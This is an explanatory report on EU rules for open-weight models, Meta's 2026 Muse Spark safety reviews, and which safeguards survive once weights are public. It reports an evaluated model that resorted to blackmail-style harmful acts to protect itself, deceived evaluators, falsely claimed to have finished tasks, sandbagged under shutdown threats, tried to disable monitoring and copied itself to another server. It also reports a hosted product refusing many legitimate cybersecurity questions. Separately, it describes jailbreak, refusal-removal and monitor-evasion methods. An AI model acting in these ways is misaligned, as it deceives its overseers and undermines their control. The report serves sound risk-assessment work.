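The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The exemption exists because open models support research and innovation, and because public weights already provide some of the transparency that the documentation is for. But being able to inspect a model does not make it less dangerous, so providers of systemic-risk models must test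 them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

Europe's threshold is a tenth of California's, so any model large enough to fall under SB 53 would normally be in the EU's systemic-risk category. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that a frontier release by Meta would fall into this category. Meta would therefore gain no exemption under Article 53 by releasing its strongest models under an open-source licence.

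For less powerful models, the licence matters. The European Commission lists four kinds of restriction that forfeit the exemption:

- limits to non-commercial or research use;
- bans on distributing the model or its components;
- extra licensing requirements for companies above a certain number of users;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

LLaMA 1's research-only terms would have disqualified it from the exemption. The clause in every later Llama licence about companies with more than 700 million monthly users would also have disqualified those models, because a company can't claim the exemption for a model if it uses the licence to keep out large competitors.

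The Commission is more flexible than the Open Source Initiative about safety restrictions. It lets a licence restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular people. The Commission would probably accept a narrow ban on weapons development, although such a ban would break the Initiative's rule against restricting fields of use. Some of Llama's wider bans, such as the one on operating critical infrastructure, might be harder to justify as proportionate.

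Meta could also keep "some pieces" proprietary without losing the exemption. A provider must publish the weights, information about the architecture and enough information for people to use the model, but it does not have to publish the training code. It may sell optional extras, including a premium version with more advanced features, as long as the open model works without them. It may not charge for support that people need in order to use the model at all.

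A company that trains a language model with 5 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights under a standard open-source licence qualifies for the exemption. If it adds a user limit like Llama's to the licence, it must produce the full documentation. If it instead trains the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, it cannot use the exemption under any licence unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

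The Commission treats someone who alters a model, for example by fine-tuning it, as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its rough threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far less, so a person who did this and shared the result would probably not become responsible under these rules, even though the change might make the model much more dangerous. The Commission could argue otherwise in a serious case, because its underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk.

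Excluding Europe in the licence would not necessarily exempt Meta from the act either. If another company puts a model into a product and sells it in the EU, the model's developer still counts as the provider unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use there. Llama 4's EU exclusion still allowed such products, so a similar clause for a future model would probably not exempt Meta.

### The Commission's powers and Meta's refusal to sign the code

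The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Muse Spark therefore came out at a time when the rules applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. (Models already on the market before August 2025, including Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.)

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $200 billion, the limit would be $6 billion, or 6,000 times California's maximum for one violation. Refusing a request for information can also lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market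 access*.

The European Commission plans to start with technical discussions with companies rather than fines. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if they are not sufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can then make legally binding. European competition authorities settle many cases in a similar way.

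The Commission can also order a recall, but this would not affect copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. The Commission's power to evaluate an open model is therefore most useful before release.

Companies can show they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign it on 18 July 2025, the same day the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Most of the companies with the most advanced models did sign, according to the Commission.

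Meta must still comply with the law even though it rejected the code. The European Commission expects companies outside the code to explain how their own measures meet the same obligations, for instance by comparing each one with the code's measures. These companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, and they cannot use commitments under the code to argue for a lower fine. Meta could offer its framework and preparedness reports as evidence, but the Commission would not have to accept Meta's judgement that a model's risk was moderate, and could test the model itself.

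## What Meta's reviews of Muse Spark found, April to July 2026

Meta reviewed three Muse Spark models under its new framework between April and July 2026. It approved all three as hosted models and none for public download. Before safeguards, it rated all three high-risk for chemical and biological weapons, and by version 1.1 it could not rule out a high rating for cyberattacks either. Each time, it concluded that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Its evidence that the safeguards work is strong for direct requests for dangerous information but weaker for persistent attackers. The results on the model's behaviour are the least certain, because Muse Spark often recognised that it was being tested.

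Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the model launched on 8 April. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers the setting in which several copies of the model reason together, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers an update that Meta also offered to outside developers.

| Model | Date of report | Deployment Meta approved | High risk before safeguards |
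|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 28 April | The Meta AI assistant, with no API | Chemical and biological |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 3 June | A text chat within Meta AI, with no user tools | Chemical and biological |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Meta AI and an API for outside developers | Chemical and biological; cyber |

In the first two reviews, Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed users would not have the weights. Meta also promised another report if it deployed Muse Spark in a substantially different way. Neither review can therefore serve as clearance for an open release. The July approval covers only Meta AI and the API.

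### How the first review worked

Meta tested Muse Spark at regular intervals during training, then tested the launch candidates and made a final assessment before general release. In each area of risk, it rated the model first without safeguards and then with them, following the order set by the framework. Meta also gave early versions to a small percentage of its users before the final assessment, which the framework allows. Before doing so, it made a preliminary assessment and switched on the chemical and biological safeguards.

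The tests used three versions of the model, and a result for one does not necessarily apply to the others:

- Muse Spark by itself, which had learned to refuse some requests but had no filters around it;
- a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training, which Meta used to look for the upper limit of the model's abilities;
- Meta AI, the finished product, which adds Meta's instructions, tools and filters.

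The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk were the key decision-makers on the risk ratings. They consulted Meta's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. Outside organisations supplied tests and results, but Meta describes no role for them in approving the launch.

The AI company Faculty helped design the weapons tests, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio supplied others. Irregular, a security company, ran its own private hacking challenges. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, ran its own tests of whether Muse Spark would act against its developer. HandshakeAI's staff spent about 149 hours trying to get past Muse Spark's refusals by hand. Scale AI also ran tests that Meta called independent, but Meta had bought 49 per cent of the company the year before.

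The report is dated 20 days after the launch, so outsiders apparently could not check the full evidence when the model was released. They also have to rely on Meta's account of some of the work done by outside groups. For several of Apollo's most worrying findings, Meta gave descriptions such as "often" instead of numbers.

### Chemical and biological tests

Meta first tested Muse Spark's knowledge of science that has both good and harmful uses. On practical virology questions, the model scored well above human experts and about the same as its main rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta left out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it refused too many of the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes two open-weight models.

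| Subject of the test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 26.1 |
| Work with human pathogens | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.3 | 53.8 | 44.9 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 77.5 | 89.9 | 79.5 | 64.7 |

Muse Spark's scores show far more knowledge than those of the best Llama model Meta had released. They do not establish whether it could help someone build a weapon, since a vaccine researcher needs much of the same knowledge.

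Meta and Faculty therefore wrote 44 tasks about the obstacles that normally stop an attacker. Fifteen were about chemical agents, 16 about biological agents and 13 about planning and carrying out an attack. Meta gave the tasks to the helpful-only model on an isolated computer cluster, and used a jailbreak to overcome its remaining refusals. Another AI model marked the answers using experts' marking schemes. Meta called a task "possibly enabling" if the answers earned at least half the points on average.

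Muse Spark reached that level on 30 of the 44 tasks: 10 chemical, 8 biological and 12 on planning and execution. An unnamed open-weight model, which Meta considered close to the best available, reached it on 29.

Because Meta had changed its baseline, it rated Muse Spark high-risk even though attackers could already download a model that did about as well. This comparison suggests that publishing Muse Spark's weights might not have helped attackers much more than existing open-weight models did, at least with these tasks.

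The scores are rough. The open-weight model that did so well also graded the answers, including its own. Meta's experts listed critical failures that could ruin an attack but disagreed about how to define them, and Meta left them out of the published scores. A plan could therefore score well and still not work. But the models had no internet access or other tools, so a real attacker might get more help than the tests suggest. A second group of consultants read some of Muse Spark's answers and agreed that, without safeguards, it could make an attack easier.

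Meta rated the model high-risk because it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack. This matches Wang's later remark to Bloomberg about biological risk. The rating was cautious, because none of the listed tests compared people working with and without the model, as Meta's Llama 3.1 studies had. Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help well-resourced groups develop new biological weapons. It thought this risk might be similar, but considered it less relevant to a chat assistant without an API.

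### The safeguards and the evidence for them

A developer can first filter dangerous material out of the training data. This layer has the least evidence. Meta's chapter on chemical and biological safeguards describes no such filtering, and the virology scores show that Muse Spark had learned a great deal about the subject even if Meta did filter the data.

The next two layers are safety training, which teaches the model to refuse, and filters that screen requests. Meta mostly tested them together. Its best-known result comes from BioTIER, whose 501 requests cover dangerous pathogens, research that could make them worse and knowledge that could help someone cause a pandemic. Meta AI refused 98.0 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 95.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, about 75 per cent for GPT-5.4, about 60 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21.2 per cent for Kimi K2.5.

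The 98 per cent figure is good evidence that the finished product refused direct requests. It does not show how the model's weights would perform alone, because Meta gave no BioTIER score for Muse Spark without the surrounding product. The comparison with rivals also favours Meta, which tested its own consumer product against models it reached through developer APIs, where filters may have been weaker than in the rivals' own apps.

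In other tests, the balance between training and filters varied by subject. When researchers asked the models to play a scammer in a simulated conversation, Muse Spark on its own complied 68.8 per cent of the time. Meta AI complied no more than 0.4 per cent of the time, so almost all of the protection came from the filters around the model. But when Meta made 600 direct requests for help with cyberattacks, Muse Spark on its own complied with only 1.5 per cent. Meta AI complied with 0.2 per cent in its ordinary mode and 2.2 per cent in its Thinking mode, so most of the protection came from the model's training.

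Meta then repeated the BioTIER requests with five standard jailbreaks, such as disguising a request as a poem. Meta AI still refused between 92.6 and 99.2 per cent of them, far above the framework's example pass marks. A real attacker can change tactics after each refusal, but these jailbreaks were set in advance.

A broader test, StrongREJECT v2, did include adaptive attacks. It began with 202 requests for various kinds of harmful help and applied increasingly strong jailbreaks to those the model refused. In the last stage, another AI model held a conversation of up to five turns and revised its approach after each failure. By the end, attacks had succeeded on 52 per cent of the requests to Meta AI in Thinking mode. The figure was 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 81.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

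Muse Spark alone did better than Meta AI, at 44.6 per cent. Meta traced the difference mainly to Meta AI's instructions, which made the model more willing to help. It changed those instructions before launch, which reduced Meta AI's figure from 63 to 52 per cent. The test is a better guide than the BioTIER score to what a determined attacker could do, although it was not specifically about weapons, and ordinary users could not automate attacks as easily because they had only a chat window.

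Human testers at HandshakeAI succeeded in 9 of 58 attempts against Meta AI. After Meta made changes, the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and 2 succeeded. The testers focused on subjects such as violent crime and self-harm, so these results are not direct evidence about biological weapons.

The last layer is monitoring for repeated misuse and for worrying patterns in a user's activity over time. Meta published no results for this layer and said that describing all its safeguards would weaken them. That is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but Meta could probably have disclosed how many simulated attackers the monitoring caught without helping real attackers much.

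These protections also made Meta AI less useful. It refused 30.3 per cent of legitimate cybersecurity questions in its ordinary mode and 17.6 per cent in Thinking mode, compared with 11.0 per cent for Muse Spark alone. Meta acknowledged that the product's protections might be too aggressive.

### Cybersecurity tests

Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk moderate or lower without relying on safeguards. The model was good at short, separate tasks but could not combine them into a complete attack.

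On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, Muse Spark succeeded on 65.4 per cent of first attempts, against 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In a set of 198 challenges, it solved 86.4 per cent within ten attempts. That was above the framework's 75 per cent mark, so the rating depended on harder tests.

One of these was CyberGym, in which the model reads a description of a real flaw in an open-source program, along with the program's code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Muse Spark succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the open-weight Kimi K2.5 (41.3 per cent) but much less often than Claude Opus 4.6 (66.6 per cent). Muse Spark usually found the right part of the code, but it mostly relied on reading, while Claude also ran the program and watched what went wrong.

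Irregular gave Muse Spark 20 attempts at each of its private challenges. The model solved 19 of the 27 that tested a single skill, but none of the ten full scenarios, which required moving through several connected computers. It often broke into the first machine when the weakness was familiar, but got no further. These results are the best evidence for the moderate rating, because Irregular ran the tests with its own software and Meta got similar results with a different setup.

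Meta also looked at large-scale fraud. In 852 simulated scam conversations, Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100 for how convincing and consistent it was, slightly above Kimi K2.5's 54.0. One AI model played the victim and another judged the result, so the score is weak evidence of how many real people would have fallen for the scam. Charlemagne Labs, which designed the test, also analysed the economics of fraud for Meta and found that persuasive conversation was not the main obstacle for criminals.

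### Loss-of-control tests

To assess the risk of loss of control, Meta tested whether Muse Spark could defeat either pre-release testing or post-release monitoring, the two controls in Meta's framework.

Muse Spark seemed far from speeding up AI research so much that Meta's testing could not keep up. In 30 machine learning competitions, it did well enough for a medal 15.8 per cent of the time, against Meta's warning level of 60 per cent. It came closer on programming tasks that take a professional more than an hour, solving 42.9 per cent against a warning level of about 50 per cent.

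Meta also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide its abilities. When Meta told Muse Spark to sandbag on chemistry and biology questions, its score fell by about 32 percentage points, while its general knowledge score barely changed. When Meta also told it to keep the plan out of its written reasoning, a second AI model that read the reasoning still caught the sandbagging more than 90 per cent of the time.

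Meta also tested whether Muse Spark would underperform without being instructed to, by telling it that a high score might lead to restrictions or shutdown. Its average score fell by no more than about 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant on two of six tests. Meta called this "emerging evidence" of sandbagging. The effect was too small to change the biological rating, which was already high.

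Meta tested monitoring with SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. Muse Spark completed both tasks 36.2 per cent of the time without a monitor, 8.8 per cent of the time when a monitor checked its actions, and less than 2 per cent of the time when the monitor could also read its reasoning.

Muse Spark had more worrying tendencies than these low success rates suggest. The Agentic Misalignment test puts a model in charge of a fictional company's email and threatens its goal or its continued operation. The model can protect itself only by doing harm, such as blackmail. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The framework's example limit was 50 per cent, so Muse Spark passed by less than the test's statistical uncertainty. Meta dated the framework the day before it launched the model,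 and may well have known the score when it published that limit.

In Apollo's tests, Muse Spark misled people or concealed information 8 per cent of the time on average, even without strong pressure to reach its goal. The rate was 30 per cent in impossible coding tasks, where it falsely claimed to have finished. Under strong pressure, it also tried to switch off monitoring and often copied itself to another server. Apollo's scenarios made these actions unusually easy, so the results do not show that the model could escape from Meta's real systems.

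Meta rated the risk moderate or lower mainly because Muse Spark lacked the skill to act secretly for long. That is a reasonable basis for approving a chat assistant, which could not take such actions anyway, but not for approving a more capable model with the same tendencies.

### When Muse Spark recognised a test

A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested, might behave well only because of the test. Apollo found more evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. Muse Spark described scenarios as "alignment tests", sometimes named Apollo, and gave the test as a reason for behaving well.

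Meta then searched the model's written reasoning in its own behavioural tests for signs that it recognised it was being tested. On average, Meta found at least a suspicion of testing in 10.9 per cent of cases and clear recognition in 3.9 per cent. The rate was much higher on public tests than on private ones. The detailed results give 17.6 and 1.0 per cent, but the summary gives 19.8 and 2.0 per cent, and Meta does not explain the discrepancy. On DeceptionBench, a public test of honesty, the rate was nearly 36 per cent. The gap between public and private tests may have arisen because Muse Spark's training data included material about the public ones, or because Meta's private ones were more realistic.

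To see whether this mattered, Meta compared answers in which the model mentioned a test with answers in which it did not. Three tests showed a clear difference, and in all three the model did better when it mentioned a test:

- It correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions more than 80 per cent of the time, against about 57 per cent.
- It invented details about missing images 14 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent.
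- It was slightly better at following the right instructions when two sets conflicted.

The effect on the overall scores was probably small. On the unanswerable questions, for example, the model mentioned a test in only about 8 per cent of its answers, so the improvement would raise its total score by about 2 percentage points. This assumes that the model always says when it suspects a test, and Meta acknowledged that it might not.

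Meta's conclusion that awareness had a limited effect is also less certain than it sounds. Meta said that 3 of 20 evaluations were affected but published comparisons for only 9. Two of those had just three answers in which the model mentioned a test, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The comparisons left out MASK and Agentic Misalignment, the two behavioural tests that Meta singled out in its loss-of-control assessment. Apollo was more cautious about its own results, telling Meta that the level of awareness "poses significant challenges to accurately and reliably interpret propensity results".

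This problem affects the biological findings much less. Muse Spark voiced suspicion that it was being tested in at most 2.1 per cent of its answers on any of the biological capability tests Meta checked, and never on the refusal tests. Even if it hid some ability, the high rating would still be correct. Good scores for honesty and restraint are more doubtful, because they may show only how the model behaves when it suspects a test. Bad scores, such as 47.7 per cent on Agentic Misalignment, are harder to dismiss for that reason, although an artificial scenario can also produce behaviour that would not occur in real use.

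### The shorter review of Contemplating mode

For Muse Spark Contemplating, Meta repeated only the tests in which longer reasoning might matter to someone using a chat window, and left out abilities that would need API access or public weights. Scores rose modestly on most of the biology tests, for example from 87.3 to 93.7 per cent on errors in laboratory protocols. The refusal rate on BioTIER was slightly lower, at 95.4 per cent. Meta kept the same risk ratings and safeguards.

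Meta did not repeat the full set of hacking tests, but it checked whether several copies of Muse Spark working together would be better at hacking. On some of the hardest challenges, it gave a similar multi-copy setup the same budget as ordinary Muse Spark, from $10 to $500 per challenge. Ordinary Muse Spark solved more of the challenges through repeated attempts, so Meta had good grounds to keep the earlier rating.

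The sandbagging test was less conclusive because Meta used the finished product, with its refusals active. When Meta threatened to discontinue the model, refusals on the human pathogen test rose from 2.1 to 55.9 per cent, but accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall. Meta thought the model had mistaken the threat for a jailbreak, and found no sign in its reasoning that it planned to withhold information. But Meta accepted that it could not clearly separate a safety refusal from a strategic one, since both leave the question unanswered. The helpful-only version used in April would have reduced this problem.

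### What changed with version 1.1

Muse Spark 1.1 was the first version with an API for general use by outside developers, who could write their own instructions for it, connect it to tools and build agents that carry out tasks. Meta therefore based its review on the API, which gave users more freedom than Meta AI did. Meta had also let a small group of outside users try the model before launch.

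The main change was in cybersecurity, where Meta could no longer rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a serious attack. The scores below are percentages. A higher score is better only on the refusal test, and a lower score means safer behaviour in the last two rows.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering flaws in real software | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
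| Cybench: hacking challenges, first attempt | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| CyScenarioBench: Irregular's full attack scenarios | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| BioTIER: refusal of dangerous biology requests | 98.0 | 97.7 | 69.2 | 94.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment: harmful actions | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo: agent hijacked by hidden instructions | 11.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Muse Spark 1.1 became much better at individual hacking tasks but still almost never completed a full attack. It also remained well behind its rivals, scoring lower on CyberGym than Claude Opus 4.6 had by April. Meta's high rating was therefore cautious, and the company did not use the existence of stronger models as a reason to lower it.

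Meta found that the model was somewhat more capable in biology but posed no new kind of risk there. It kept the high rating, checked that the existing safeguards still worked and added others designed for the API. To guard against cyberattacks, it combined refusals with monitoring for persistent misuse. The model complied with 2.8 per cent of harmful requests in one private test and 3.9 per cent in another that covered catastrophic misuse. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower in both areas.

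The model also seemed to resist jailbreaks much better. Attacks succeeded on 0.5 per cent of StrongREJECT v2 requests, compared with 25.2 per cent for the first Muse Spark. But Meta had reported 44.6 per cent for that model in April, so the two reviews probably used different versions of the test or its attacks. The improvement is likely to be real, but comparing the July figure with April's is not a reliable way to measure it.

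The fall in harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment, from 47.7 to 1.1 per cent, is harder to interpret. Better training could explain it, but some of the improvement could also come from the model recognising the scenario. The test is public, and version 1.1 scored much higher on a test of working out its surroundings, averaging 55.1 per cent, up from 29.3. Meta kept its loss-of-control rating at moderate or lower, including for agents that developers build through the API.

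Meta recommended that these developers add safeguards of their own, such as strict limits on which tools the model can use.

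## Which safeguards remain once weights are public

If Meta published Muse Spark's weights, most of the protections it tested between April and July 2026 would remain on its own servers. A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards that come from training. These include its refusals, which people can remove cheaply by fine-tuning, and any gaps in its knowledge of dangerous subjects, if the developer kept that material out of the training data. Experiments suggest that such gaps are much harder to undo, but the most thorough experiments used small models. Keeping most components other than the weights private mainly protects the developer's business, but keeping the weights of a very capable model private reduces risk, at least until someone else publishes an equally capable one.

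### What comes with the download

| Safeguard in a hosted model | Does it come with the weights? | What someone with a private copy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data without dangerous material | Yes, as gaps in what the model knows | Try to teach the model the missing material, or include it in a prompt |
| Refusal training | Yes | Weaken or remove it by fine-tuning |
| The developer's standing instructions | No | Write different ones |
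| Filters on requests and answers | Only if the developer publishes them | Leave them out or switch them off |
| Account limits and bans | No | Make unlimited requests |
| Monitoring for suspicious patterns | No | Work unobserved |
| Repairs and withdrawal | No | Keep using the old version |

Refusal training still stops a person who downloads a model and asks it for something dangerous, but it does little against someone who trains the model further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes refusals, so users can also weaken this safeguard by accident. Meta gave its open model extra safety training, according to the company's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).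 That training is therefore most useful against people who run the model unaltered.

One competent team can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for anyone to download. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should consider experts and ordinary users together, since ordinary users can use models that experts have altered.

Losing the filters can matter more than losing the refusals. In Meta's scam test, almost all of Muse Spark's protection came from the filters around it, so a downloaded copy would have complied with most requests even if nobody had altered it.

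Other companies can rebuild some of these layers. Very large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many customers use them through a hosting company, which can add its own filters, check identities and ban accounts. This helps against casual misuse, but a determined attacker can choose a careless host or rent private machines. Tse and colleagues also report that people who upload altered versions of a model do not reliably keep its restrictions on use.

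### Fifty attempts at a 98 per cent refusal rate

Suppose a hosted model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, about the rate Meta AI achieved on BioTIER. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, because the chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. With 150 attempts, the chance of getting at least one answer is about 95 per cent.

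If the developer suspends an account after three refused requests about weapons, an attacker has only about a 6 per cent chance of getting an answer from each account. Making 50 failed attempts would take 17 accounts.

One answer is also unlikely to be enough for a serious project. At this refusal rate, getting ten answers would take about 500 attempts on average. A monitoring team should be able to notice 490 refused requests about weapons. It could then block the user, fix the weakness that let the ten answers through and, in a serious case, contact the police.

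A person with a downloaded copy faces none of these obstacles. A simple program could make the 500 attempts overnight, and nobody else would see them. A 98 per cent refusal rate is useful alongside a hosted service's other defences, but it offers very little protection on its own.

Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse a certain request every time, so repeating it achieves nothing and the calculation overstates the danger. An attacker may also learn from each refusal and succeed more often than calculated. Still, simple repetition sometimes works. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model occasionally refused, and that the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

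### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals altogether. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI studied how much this would matter. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

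The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They also trained it on specialist biology data and taught it to use a web browser better. They trained it for hacking on 264 practice challenges.

Removing the refusals greatly raised the model's score on one test, which asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The normal model scored about 0 per cent because it always refused. The altered model scored above OpenAI's estimate of about 20 per cent for human experts. A reviewer who tested only the normal model would not have discovered this ability.

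The altered model was still not much more capable than others of its time. OpenAI compared it with its hosted model o3, which it had judged below its "High" risk threshold. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

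The version of gpt-oss trained for cyberattacks failed in all five simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints, and so did o3. The training made little difference because most of the model's mistakes came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Later models may not have these weaknesses, so the result is reassuring only about gpt-oss.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss.

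The study has limits. OpenAI was testing its own product, its specialist training sets were fairly small, and its agent software was basic. The researchers also did not try to restore the dangerous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though a well-funded attacker might. But the design is good because it measures what someone could make from the weights.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

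OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's training, but this made no clear difference. The model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got much better results with a strict filter and smaller models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one of them on all the data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter deleted every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A gentler version used a second AI model to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computation.

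The team measured dangerous knowledge with questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. In one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. The models still failed to learn much of it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. One of the best of these, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not restore the missing biology in the filtered models.

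Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, and they did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Adding the safeguard that disrupts processing reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably point out that a model offers limited extra help if the attacker can find the passage without it.

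The bigger doubt is whether the method would hold up against better-funded attacks and in larger models. Each fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The attacker in OpenAI's study had thousands of times as much to spend. Large models may be better at working out missing facts from the material that remains. The method also suits specialist knowledge, such as virology, better than hacking, which relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

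Research from 2026 has not removed these doubts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by an international group of scientists, says filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant as the alternatives. That figure appears to come from *Deep Ignorance*, so it is not independent confirmation. The Consensus also reports that the best methods for making a trained model forget something withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues cited work suggesting that such methods hide knowledge more than they remove it.

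The strongest safeguard, filtering the training data, has to be in place before training starts. This is awkward for a company that trains a hosted model and later decides to open a version of it. Muse Spark's weights already encoded a great deal of virology at launch, and an open model built from them would start with the same information. Meta could train a separate model on filtered data, but this would cost much more than adding refusals to an existing one.

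### What a review before open release must add

A review of a hosted model can concentrate on the finished product, including its filters and account controls. A review of an open release has to ignore those and consider the many versions that other people might make. It should test:

- a version fine-tuned to stop refusing and to become better at dangerous tasks, with the browser, code tools and agent software an attacker could add;
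- versions altered in other ways, for example by editing or compressing the weights or merging them with another model;
- how much time, money and skill it takes to defeat each safeguard;
- whether ordinary customisation weakens the safeguards by accident;
- whether the open model would help people attack a related hosted one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. They could test attacks on a private copy without being noticed, then try the successful ones on the hosted service. If a company keeps its best model closed but releases the weights of a similar one, the release could weaken the protections on both.

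Developers rarely publish tests of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release, as far as its authors knew. Most research on the subject also focuses on fine-tuning and neglects other ways to alter a model. Fine-tuning can itself vary in data, length and settings, so a model that withstands one attempt may fail under another. According to the Singapore document, it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

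Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability limits for open releases than for hosted ones. Meta's April 2026 framework uses the same limit for both but tests open models against stronger attackers. The two approaches would lead to the same result if reviewers could find the most dangerous version of a model. Because reviewers can't be sure they have found it, a lower limit is safer, and it would also leave some room for better tools that appear after release.

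Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is a defensible reading of a small body of evidence. But a review should still cover loss of control, because open release would remove Meta's monitoring, one of the two controls in the company's own framework.

### Which components are worth withholding

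The weights of a very capable model are the clearest example of something attackers need and cannot easily replace. While the weights stay private, every layer in the table above continues to work, and the developer can fix a safeguard that fails.

Developers can also withhold weights for a limited time. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to its joint framework with Concordia AI. It gave selected security organisations access in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the model, but it does not make the release easier to reverse.

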